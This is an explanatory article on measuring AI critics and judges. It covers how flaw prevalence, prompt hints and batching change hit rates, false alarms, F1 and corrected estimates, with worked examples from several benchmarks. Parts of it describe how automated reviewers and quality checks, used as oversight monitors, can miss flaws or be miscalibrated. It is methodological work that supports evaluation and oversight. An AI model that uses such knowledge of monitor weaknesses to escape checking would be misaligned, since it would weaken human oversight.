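# How flaw prevalence and "an error exists" instructions distort evaluations of AI critics

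## What a critique evaluation measures, and how flaw prevalence and instructions can distort it

A critique evaluation tests how well a language model finds mistakes in a piece of work. The experimenter gives the model (the critic) a set of items, such as scientific papers, programs or mathematical solutions, and compares the critic's reports with the actual flaws. Usually some items have a known flaw and some have none. These evaluations matter because people now use language models to review code, referee papers and audit the output of other models. Critics are also part of plans for scalable oversight, the effort in AI safety to supervise systems whose work people can no longer easily check themselves.

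A critic's score depends on its ability, but also on two of the experimenter's choices, which are the share of items that contain flaws (the flaw prevalence) and whether the prompt suggests there is a flaw to find. Either choice can change the score without changing the critic's ability to tell good work from bad.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, prepared four copies of each of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They left one copy unchanged as the flawless control, an item believed to contain no flaw. A language model wrote seeded flaws, meaning deliberate errors whose place and nature are on record, into the other three. Each of these copies received up to four flaws: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation, and one of a general kind, such as an abstract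 that contradicts the body of the paper. The 357 errors ranged from subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) to blatant (an equation whose units make no sense).

The simplest prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, while another ran to 978 lines of instructions. To score the reports, three language models from different developers compared each one with the record of seeded flaws and voted on which flaws it had caught. They agreed unanimously on the first vote in 93.5% of cases, though a human checked their verdicts on only one paper. The clean copies needed a different procedure because real papers contain mistakes of their own, so a complaint about a clean copy may be right. For these copies, the scoring pipeline sorted the definite complaints into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases.

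Many evaluations require less than a full report. In *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, the critic reads a worked solution that experts have already checked, labels it correct or flawed, and names any error it finds. The label and the named error are scored separately, since a critic can correctly label a solution as flawed but name the wrong error. Scoring rules vary in strictness. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, counts a success if any error the critic reports matches the inserted one, so a critic that reports more errors has more chances to succeed.

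### Hits, false alarms and precision

Take the simple case in which the critic either flags an item or passes it. Suppose the test has 100 flawed items and 100 flawless controls, with these results:

| | Critic flags a flaw | Critic flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | 90 (hits) | 10 (misses) |
| Flawless control | 20 (false alarms) | 80 (correct passes) |

The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of flawed items that the critic flags (90 out of 100). The false-alarm rate is the share of flawless controls that it flags (20 out of 100). Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed (90 out of 110, or 82%). The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each use one row of the table, but precision combines both rows, so it depends on how many items of each kind the experimenter included.

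Papers use different names for these quantities. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats correct code as the positive class, so its "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejected, which is a false alarm in the table above. Papers also use different denominators. The false-positive rate that Zubeldia and colleagues report is the share of complaints about clean papers that were false, which does not directly measure how many clean papers drew a false complaint. For example, on the machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced the false positives of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 12 to 9, but it also reduced the model's complaints from 131 to 69, so the reported rate rose from 9% to 13%.

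Many evaluations do not test critics on error-free work. *ProReviewer* (2026) tests an AI reviewer on 115 papers, each containing an injected error, and reports a detection rate of 27%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) plants 100 errors in ten psychology papers and acknowledges that this design does not measure false positives. Of the eleven earlier systems and benchmarks that Zubeldia and colleagues list, one fully tests for false positives on clean inputs and another does so in part. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models that review the code describing a chip's circuits, found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It recommends measuring both kinds of error on matched items.

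### Ability and readiness to flag

Why insist on the bottom row? Because a critic can raise its hit rate simply by flagging more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, gives a way to separate that readiness from real ability. The theory supposes that each item leaves the critic with some amount of evidence for a flaw. Flawed items produce more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the critic flags an item whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language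 models, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the curve lies. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The critic needs a lot of evidence before it flags a flaw when c is positive, and flags readily when c is negative.

For the critic in the table, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(20%) = −0.84, so d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c = −½(1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. If c falls to −0.72 while d′ stays the same, then z(H) = d′/2 − c = 1.78 and z(F) = −d′/2 − c = −0.34, which correspond to a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 37%. The critic now catches six more of every 100 flaws and wrongly flags seventeen more of every 100 sound items. It is no better at telling flawed items from sound ones, but it would appear to have improved in a study that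 reported only hits.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, each of which was either correct or broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. They varied whether the recommendation included a description of the recommender's own checks, and how elaborate that description was. Between no description and the most elaborate one, the pooled hit rate barely moved (99% to 100%), while false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ did not fall (2.42 and 2.68) and c dropped from −0.94 to −1.58, so the auditors had become more suspicious, not less competent.

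That d′ is a rough figure because the hit rate was 100%, and the z of 100% is infinite. Researchers adjust extreme rates slightly inward before calculating d′, and the size of the adjustment affects the result. The formulas also assume that the evidence from flawed and flawless items has the same spread, which a single pair of rates cannot confirm. A setting that looks as if it should move only the criterion may also change sensitivity. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the criterion on factual questions. Raising it moved the criterion and also increased sensitivity.

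### What "prevalence" can mean

A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the one under study, that could by itself explain a difference in results. Suppose one laboratory tests its critic only on items that contain errors and asks it to find the error, while another uses a set in which half the items are sound and asks whether there is an error. If the first critic scores higher, the test set and the wording are both confounds, because either could produce the gap even if the two critics were equally able.

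Prevalence is a difficult confound to reason about because the word can mean three things. The first is the share of flawed items in the test set, which the experimenter fixes when assembling it. The second is the experienced share, which is how common flaws appear to the critic based on whatever else it can see, such as other items in the same prompt, worked examples, or its own earlier verdicts. The third is the stated share, which is the figure given in the prompt, whether or not it is true.

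These quantities can differ, and experiments on people have deliberately varied them separately. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues in which experienced radiologists read sets of 30 chest X-rays. Each set had 15 abnormal images, and the conditions differed only in whether readers were told beforehand that the number was 9, 15 or 22. Readers who were told 22 spent about 17 to 18 seconds on each normal image, compared with 8 to 10 seconds for those who were told 9.

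The share of flawed papers in the test set may not affect how a language model critic behaves. A model's answer depends on its weights, the text it receives and the sampling settings. Anthropic's documentation describes its developer interface as stateless by default, so a developer who wants the model to take earlier turns into account has to send them again with every request. If the experimenter submits one paper per call, always with the same instruction, the critic receives the same text with paper 17 whether the other 99 papers are all flawed or all sound, and its chance of flagging paper 17 is the same too. Prevalence can still change the critic's score, because precision and accuracy pool flawed and sound papers in whatever proportion the experimenter chose.

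Unlike a critic that judges one item per call, human observers see items in sequence and remember them. Even so, they may need help to learn how common the targets are. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts looked for a type of immature blood cell at different prevalences, and both groups adjusted their criteria only when they received feedback on their answers. A single-call critic gets no such feedback, so results on human prevalence effects give little reason to expect its criterion to shift with prevalence.

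The argument has conditions that evaluations break fairly easily. It fails if the critic keeps notes between calls, or if the experimenter puts several items into one prompt to save money. *Judged in Company* (2026) cites a study in which between 1% and 27% of a model's screening decisions changed when it judged items in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. The items also have to stay comparable. If the experimenter raises the prevalence by adding flaws that are easier to spot, the hit rate will rise even if prevalence itself has no effect. A single item can also hold several flaws, which the critic sees together. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the severity of the other errors in a paper had no measurable effect on whether a reviewer caught a given one, but none of their papers had just one error, so they could not test whether the mere presence of others matters.

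A critic that reviews one item at a time can still have expectations. It may well have learned in training that work submitted for review tends to contain mistakes. That expectation would affect every call in the same way, whatever the test set contained. By contrast, the critic reads the instruction on every call, so a stated share of flawed items or a hint that an error exists can directly affect its behaviour.

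### Why comparisons between models are exposed

The same prompt can affect different models differently, so giving it to every model doesn't ensure a fair comparison. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced the one-sentence prompt with the long one, detection on the astrophysics papers rose by 25 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and by less than one for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini fell from 49 points under the short prompt to 24 under the long one, so its advantage as a reviewer in these results depends on the prompt. We can't tell from detection rates alone how much of each gain came from better discrimination and how much from a greater tendency to report errors.

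Chen and colleagues did count false alarms in their experiment, and the models diverged there too. As the description of checking grew more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations rejected by Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Claude Opus models changed by 8 and 11 points. If the experiment had used only the elaborate version, the gap between these models would have looked like a fixed difference in quality.

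Comparing hit rates across model sizes can also mislead. Dong and colleagues measured discrimination and criterion (c) in 44 open models, on questions about whether using a tool was warranted. Discrimination generally rose with size within a model family. Size did not predict the criterion across all the models, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral. The study tested judgments about when to act, and critics may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a plot of hit rate against model size mixes discrimination, which grows with size, with the criterion, which varies from release to release. Using c from another benchmark would not correct the plot, because with yes-or-no labels c is relative to that benchmark's mix of examples.

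Training stage may matter even more. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, which had only been pretrained, with the versions their developers had further trained to follow instructions. All received the same multiple-choice prompts, which contained misleading cues such as a user's remark that a certain answer was right. In four of the five families, the base model gave in to the cue less than 5% as often as its instruction-trained counterpart. In the fifth, Qwen, the base model gave in more often. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a related split when models judged who wrote a text. Base models reacted too little to a stated base rate, while most post-trained models reacted too much.

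Neither experiment used a critique task, so applying their results to critics is an inference. Suppose a developer tests successive checkpoints of a model with a prompt that assumes an error exists, and the later checkpoint is simply more responsive to what prompts assume. If d′ stayed at 2.12 while c fell from −0.22 to −0.72, the hit rate would rise from 90% to 96%, and the developer would mistakenly record progress in critique. The false alarm rate would also rise from 20% to 37%, but the developer would need to test flawless controls to detect this.

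## How the share of flawed items changes scores when the critic's behaviour stays the same

Suppose a critic has a fixed hit rate, H, and a fixed false-alarm rate, F, and the experimenter changes only π, the share of test items that are flawed. Although the critic treats each item as before, its precision, accuracy and F1 (a score that combines precision with the hit rate) will change by amounts that can be calculated from H, F and the old and new values of π.

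### Precision, accuracy and F1

Out of N items, πN are flawed and (1 − π)N are sound. The critic flags πHN of the flawed items and (1 − π)FN of the sound ones. Precision, P, is the flawed share of everything it flags:

P = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

Accuracy counts the flawed items that the critic flags and the sound items that it passes, as a share of all items:

accuracy = πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, 2PH / (P + H). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a critic needs both to be high. Substituting for P gives:

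F1 = 2πH / (π + πH + (1 − π)F)

When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed hardware code in *RTLReviewBench*, it flagged 96.5% of the buggy modules and 28.9% of the correct ones. The benchmark has one correct module for every buggy one, so the 50% row below describes the actual test. The other rows apply the same two rates to other shares of buggy modules, and the last two columns give the scores of critics that don't read the code.

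| Share flawed (π) | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | F1 if a critic flags everything | Accuracy if a critic flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 91% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 50% | 77% | 84% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 10% | 27% | 74% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 1% | 3% | 71% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 99% |

At 1% prevalence, a batch of 1,000 modules contains ten bugs. The reviewer would catch nearly all of them but would also flag 286 of the 990 correct modules, so an engineer would have to check about 30 flagged modules for each real bug. At 50% prevalence, the engineer would have to check only 1.3. Someone who read only the precision column could easily think the four rows came from four different reviewers.

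Accuracy changes less, but GPT-5.4 can still score below a critic that gives every module the same verdict. Flagging nothing is more accurate than GPT-5.4 when fewer than about 23% of modules are buggy, and flagging everything is more accurate when more than about 95% are.

The share of buggy modules can also change which of two critics scores higher. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs in the same test but flagged 13.2% of the correct modules. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, without extended thinking, missed 3.5% of the bugs and flagged only 1.8% of the correct modules. When half the modules are buggy, Haiku is more accurate, with 97.4% against Flash's 93.4%. If 90% were buggy, Flash would be more accurate, with 98.7% against 96.7%. The order switches when about 77% of the modules are buggy. Test sets with that many flawed items are not unusual, as two of the benchmarks below show.

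F1 also depends on which class the experimenter calls positive. In the table, the positive class is "buggy". If it were "correct", GPT-5.4's F1 at 10% prevalence would be 0.83 instead of 0.42, even though every verdict would be the same.

### What a critic earns by flagging everything

A critic that flags every item has H = F = 1. Its precision is π, and its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), or 0.67 when half the items are flawed and 0.89 when 80% are. More generally, a critic that flags items at random with probability q has an F1 of 2πq/(π + q). This rises with q, so a critic with no information maximises its F1 by flagging everything. An F1 of 0.85 is therefore a good result on a balanced set, but it is lower than the score from flagging everything on a set in which 80% of items are flawed.

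In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 responses that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B wrote for three tasks: composing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question was answerable. Experts labelled each response as containing an error or not. The share with errors ranged from 62% to 81%, depending on the task and on which model wrote the responses. The researchers tested twelve models of the time as error detectors and published scores averaged over four prompts.

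The paper compares these detectors with a random baseline that flags each response with a probability equal to the share of errors. For that baseline, H, F and precision all equal π, so its F1 is also π, which ranges from 0.62 to 0.81 across the six sets of responses. The twelve detectors produced 72 F1 scores on these sets, and 11 of them beat the random baseline. A critic that flagged everything would have scored between 0.77 and 0.90. Only a January 2024 version of GPT-4 beat that critic on any set, scoring 0.91 on Llama 2's maths problems, where flagging everything scores 0.89.

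The precision and recall figures don't support the conclusion that nearly all of these models were worse than guessing. On GPT-4's fact-checking responses, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.13, against 0.63 for the random baseline. It caught only 6.8% of the errors, but it never flagged a sound response, so its precision was 100%. A critic that flags at random can reliably avoid false alarms only by flagging nothing, so the model had some ability to recognise errors, but it flagged responses very rarely.

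Llama 2 70B had the best F1 on those same responses, 0.70. It caught 83.2% of the errors with a precision of 62.4%, but 62.9% of the responses contained an error, so a response it flagged was no more likely to contain an error than one picked at random. Precision equals π exactly when H equals F, so in any published result, a critic has shown some ability to discriminate only if its precision is above the share of flawed items.

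When most items are flawed, F1 is a poor way to rank critics because it heavily rewards readiness to flag. This does not undermine the main finding of Kamoi and colleagues that the strongest models of early 2024 missed most errors, since that finding is based on recall.

### Scores that do not depend on prevalence

Since H and F do not depend on prevalence, neither does any score built from them alone. The simplest is Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing:

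J = H − F

J is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random. Balanced accuracy is the average of a critic's accuracy on flawed items and on sound ones, (H + 1 − F)/2. This equals (J + 1)/2, so critics rank in the same order on both measures. GPT-5.4 has a J of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 84% in every row of the table.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that these are the right scores for choosing a judge, meaning a model that labels other models' outputs. They have a particular use in mind, which is comparing models by how often their outputs have some property, such as a safety violation. If the true share of flawed outputs is π, the share that the judge flags is:

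r = πH + (1 − π)F = F + Jπ

The share of items a judge flags is therefore a linear function of the true share of flawed items, with slope J. If two code generators differ by 10 percentage points in how often they write buggy modules, the shares that GPT-5.4 flags will differ by 6.8 points on average. A judge with a J of 0.2 would reduce the gap to 2 points, which noise could easily hide, and a judge with a J of 0 would show no gap on average.

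In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges label the same 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 63 and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy (90% to 85%) and slightly higher on F1 (0.47 to 0.45), but judge A has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49). They also ran 100,000 simulated contests among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best in 75% of contests, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. These margins depend on the simulation's assumptions. It drew each judge's two rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were worse than chance.

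The case for J is strong for comparing models and weaker for deciding which critic to deploy. Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so a team with little time for checking might reasonably prefer B. J gives one percentage point of hit rate the same weight as one point of false-alarm rate. With 83 violations and 917 sound items, a point of false-alarm rate covers eleven times as many items, so ranking by J amounts to treating a miss as eleven times as bad as a false alarm. A team that disagrees with that weighting needs to know the prevalence and how bad each kind of error actually is.

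*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses another way to keep prevalence out of the score. The critic reads step-by-step solutions to maths problems and has to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. The researchers had tried to balance the data by drawing equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but experts then found wrong steps in many of the solutions with right answers, including 52% of those in the hardest of the four subsets. The share of flawed solutions therefore rises with difficulty, from 52% in the easiest subset to 76% in the hardest, and a pooled score would have mixed the effects of prevalence and difficulty.

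Zheng and colleagues instead compute accuracy separately on flawed and sound solutions and take the harmonic mean of the two. They call this F1, but unlike the usual F1, it does not use precision or depend on π. A critic that finds fault with everything scores zero. On the hardest subset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly located the error in 32% of the flawed solutions but passed only 0.8% of the sound ones, so it scored 1.6 out of 100. Accuracy on flawed solutions is stricter than H because the critic must also locate the error, so these figures cannot be converted into J.

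The harmonic mean and balanced accuracy can still disagree. On the olympiad subset, QwQ-32B-Preview was right on 61.4% of the flawed solutions and 54.6% of the sound ones, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was right on 38.7% and 92.6%. The harmonic mean puts QwQ ahead, 58 to 55. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two accuracies, puts Qwen2.5 ahead, 66 to 58. Prevalence affects neither ranking. They differ because the harmonic mean penalises a gap between the two accuracies more. A paper that reports both accuracies lets readers choose which measure to use.

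J depends on the criterion but not on prevalence. When the critic in the earlier worked example became readier to flag, with no change in d′, its J fell from 0.70 to 0.60. For a given d′, J is highest when the criterion is neutral and falls as the criterion moves away from neutral in either direction. A prompt that makes a critic more suspicious can therefore lower its balanced accuracy without making it worse at telling flawed items from sound ones. If the critic was too reluctant to flag to begin with, the same prompt can raise its balanced accuracy.

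Something like this may have happened in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which tested GPT-4o under several prompts. On the QuixBugs programs, asking for an explanation along with the verdict raised the hit rate from 89% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 35% to 45%. J fell from 0.54 to 0.50, while d′ rose slightly, from 1.6 to 1.8. J fell much further on the HumanEval programs, from 0.71 to 0.42, as false alarms rose from 26% to 59%. The hit rate there reached 100%, where d′ is unreliable, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the criterion.

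Prevalence also affects how precisely a test can measure J. If 500 of 1,000 items are sound, a false-alarm rate of 28.9% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If only ten are sound, the standard error is 14 points. The estimate of J has the same expected value in both tests, but in the second it is too noisy to be of much use.

### Recovering a false-alarm rate that a paper leaves out

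Many papers report precision and recall but no false-alarm rate. If they also give the share of flawed items, a reader can work it out by rearranging the formula for precision:

F = πH(1 − P) / (P(1 − π))

In the example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of items were flawed, and Judge A had a hit rate of 76% and a precision of 32%. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.083 × 0.76 × 0.68 / (0.32 × 0.917), or 15%, which matches the published figure. If a paper reports F1 and recall but not precision, precision is P = F1 × H / (2H − F1). If it reports accuracy, the false-alarm rate is F = 1 − (accuracy − πH)/(1 − π).

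The formula gives Llama 2 70B a false-alarm rate of about 85% on GPT-4's fact-checking responses in ReaLMistake. Its hit rate is 83%, so J is −0.02, effectively zero. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 had a much lower F1 than Llama 2 70B on the same responses (0.21 against 0.70), but the formula gives it a false-alarm rate of about 1% and a J of 0.11. These figures are approximate because the published precision and recall are averages over four prompts, and the formula strictly applies to one prompt at a time.

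The conversion is most revealing when most of the test items are flawed. Suppose a paper reports 90% recall and 97% precision on a set in which 95% of items are flawed. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of 53%, even though both look excellent. If the precision was rounded to the nearest whole percent, its true value could be anywhere from 96.5% to 97.5%, which would put the false-alarm rate anywhere from 62% to 44%. Raw counts are much more useful than percentages in such cases.

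All the quantities must refer to the same unit. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, reports the share of its 174 instances in which a reviewer identified the known defect, and the share of all review comments that were useful. The second figure is a share of comments, not instances, so it cannot be used as P. For example, a reviewer could find every defect even if nine of the ten comments it writes on each code change are useless.

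That benchmark also has a more basic limitation, because every instance contains a known defect. With π = 1, precision is 100% for any critic that flags anything, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The results therefore contain no information about false alarms.

The same is true of the test of injected errors in *ProReviewer*. Its 115 papers come from a dataset that Dycke and Gurevych built for *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025). Each paper has an error in a finding, a result or a conclusion, and a reviewer gets credit if its review lists the error among the weaknesses. ProReviewer, which has 8 billion parameters, detected 27% of the errors. The best competing system, AI-Scientist-v2 running on a model with 397 billion parameters, detected 21%, and two systems fine-tuned on human reviews detected 2% and 5%.

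With a hit rate of 27% and an unknown false-alarm rate, J could be anywhere from −0.73 to 0.27. The gap between 27% and 21% might reflect better detection or a reviewer that objects to more things. Readiness to report seems to play a part, because some of ProReviewer's misses were errors that it had recorded in its working notes but left out of the final review. A system with the same notes and a lower threshold for including them would have scored higher.

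The data could support a better test. The researchers built the dataset by altering existing papers, so the same reviewers could also read the originals. The originals may have flaws of their own, so they would be imperfect controls, but it would still be informative if reviewers complained about the same passage in both the original and the corrupted version.

### From the share flagged to the share flawed

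In practice, a team often knows how well its critic performs but not π, the share of flawed items in the large batch of work it has run the critic over. The share that the critic flagged is a biased estimate of π. For instance, GPT-5.4 would flag 36% of a batch of modules in which 10% were buggy.

If H and F are known, the bias is easy to remove. Solving r = F + Jπ for π gives:

π = (r − F) / (H − F)

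This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the batch above, it gives (0.357 − 0.289)/0.676, or 10%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and show that the uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. Their example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%, so a 40-point gap between them is measured as 24 points.

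The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because H and F are estimates and the formula divides by J. The rates for GPT-5.4 come from 114 buggy and 114 correct modules. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the 10% estimate a 95% interval from zero to about 21%, even if the batch is unlimited in size.

Running the critic repeatedly on the same labelled items does little to narrow that range, so a better estimate of H and F needs additional labelled items. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten judgments per item from seven open-weight models that checked answers against a reference. On the balanced part of their data, the ten judgments carried as much information as one or two independent ones, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again.

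Other methods use labels more efficiently. In the simplest, prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample from the batch, measure how much the critic's flagged share exceeds the true flawed share in that sample, and subtract the difference from the critic's flagged share for the whole batch. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The older method still has a practical advantage, because a team can in principle measure H and F once and reuse them on later batches with a different share of flawed items. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased in that case, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the item is flawed.

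That condition requires H and F to be the same in the new batch as in the labelled set, and a change of prompt is enough to break it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that GPT-4o had H = 98% and F = 26% on HumanEval with a plain prompt, but H = 100% and F = 59% when the prompt also asked for an explanation. Suppose a team measures the rates with the first prompt and then reviews a new batch with the second. If 10% of the new programs are buggy, the critic will flag 63% of the batch, and the "corrected" estimate will be 51%. Smaller changes of wording also matter. Kamoi and colleagues found that asking models to detect errors in a response gave a recall 17 points higher, on average, than asking them to evaluate whether it was valid, under the same definition of an error. The effect varied widely and was very small for the strongest models.

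A different mix of items can distort scores similarly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two smaller models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. In one of the comparisons that used the same rates to correct both models' scores, the correction gave a confident but wrong result, making the more accurate model look less accurate. The analogous mistake with critics would be to measure H and F on one model's work and apply them to another's, or to measure H on seeded flaws and apply it to natural ones.

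Any such mismatch causes a larger error when J is low. If the true false-alarm rate is 5 points higher than the assumed one and 10% of items are flawed, the estimate is off by about 7 points for a critic with a J of 0.68 and by about 22 points for one with a J of 0.2. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, Fiedler found that correcting with the same rates for both models left more bias than not correcting. When J is zero, the flagged share doesn't depend on the true share, so the formula has no solution.

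The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With r = 0, the numerator is −F, so for any judge that is better than chance the estimate is zero or negative, however many flaws there are. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but these notes didn't affect the pass-or-fail verdict because the developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

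When such a check does flag something, the estimated share of flawed conversations depends heavily on the check's false-alarm rate, which few teams measure. Zhang and colleagues work through a check that flags 10% of conversations and catches about 20% of the flawed ones. If it never raises a false alarm, the true share of flawed conversations is 50%. If it wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, the true share is 33%. They offer these results only as a rough indication of scale, because they had not measured the false-alarm rate and their 20% figure counted recurring patterns of failure instead of individual conversations.

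## When the critic sees many items together and picks up how common flaws are

Precision changes with the share of flawed items even when the critic's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. But a critic that sees many items together may pick up how common flaws are, and then those two rates can change as well.

A model can pick up how common flaws are from the other items in a prompt, its own earlier verdicts, labeled worked examples, or earlier turns in a long conversation. Most of the relevant experiments tested other kinds of judgment, such as moderating comments or rating search results, so applying their results to critics is partly an inference.

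### Verdicts depend on the rest of the batch

The most detailed measurements come from *Judged in Company*. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each judged 2,000 items on three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, marking short science answers against a reference answer, and guessing a customer's star rating from the review's text. The models judged every item alone and also in randomly filled batches of 25. The researchers repeated this with three independent divisions of the items and converted the ratings into yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a student's answer was correct.

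Moving the items to new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions on harm and marking. Some decisions would have changed anyway, because models react to trivial edits, but renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 4–8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were steadier, but new batches still changed 6–15% of their decisions. On star ratings, where the models were nearly always right, the figure was only 3–4%.

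These changes barely affected AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of quality. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen positive item, such as a harmful comment, above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. On harm and marking, AUROC in batches differed from AUROC on single items by between −0.033 and +0.010. Average quality can stay the same while individual verdicts change, because the errors can fall on different items. If a model is wrong about 20 of 100 items in each of two runs, 0 to 40 of its verdicts could differ between the runs.

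AUROC also depends only on how a model ranks the items, so a change in how readily the model flags them doesn't affect it. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time but only 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. Granite's flagged share fell from 59% to 43%, and GLM-4's stayed at 48%. In signal detection terms, batching made Gemma-4's criterion stricter without harming its discrimination. Hit rates from a batched study and a single-item study may therefore not be comparable, even if both test sets have the same share of flawed items.

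Smaller batches help only a little. Even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from the single-item ones. The majority verdict over fifteen random batches still differed from the single-item verdict on 8–18% of items. The batched verdicts were not necessarily worse, since in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority agreed with the human label on more than half of the disputed items.

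### Order, slot and membership

Three things change when an item moves to a new batch: which items share the prompt (the membership), the order of those items, and the item's own slot. The researchers separated these by changing some and keeping others. For Qwen3-8B on the harm task, the results were:

| What the researchers changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the other items | 9.3% |
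| Order of the whole batch, including the item's own slot | 12.8% |
| Membership and order, but not the item's slot | 13.0% |
| Membership, order and slot | 14.9% |

Reordering the whole batch changes everything except which items are in it, so the gap between 12.8% and 14.9% is the main effect of membership, about a seventh of the total.

These percentages depend on how many items are close calls, so the researchers also estimated the effects on an underlying score, assuming that the critic says "yes" whenever the score passes a threshold. On this scale, the order of the neighbours accounted for 42–69% of the difference between two random batches, and the item's slot accounted for 9–32%. Membership accounted for 11–22% in the runs that measured it most precisely. Small effects on the score can change many decisions. When half of all decisions are positive, context effects that account for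 1% of the variance in scores change 4.5% of decisions, and those that account for 10% change 14.4%.

Prevalence could affect a critic's verdicts through the order of a batch as well as through its membership, the smaller component. The share of flawed items depends only on which items are in the batch, but their order determines how many flawed items, and how many "flawed" verdicts, come before a given item. Even if two batches contain the same items, a critic may have flagged all of the last eight items in one and only four of the last eight in the other.

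### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

In a batched prompt, the other items could influence a verdict through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already written. To test these two routes separately, the researchers cut off the model's answer just before its verdict on a chosen item, edited one part of the context, and recorded the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

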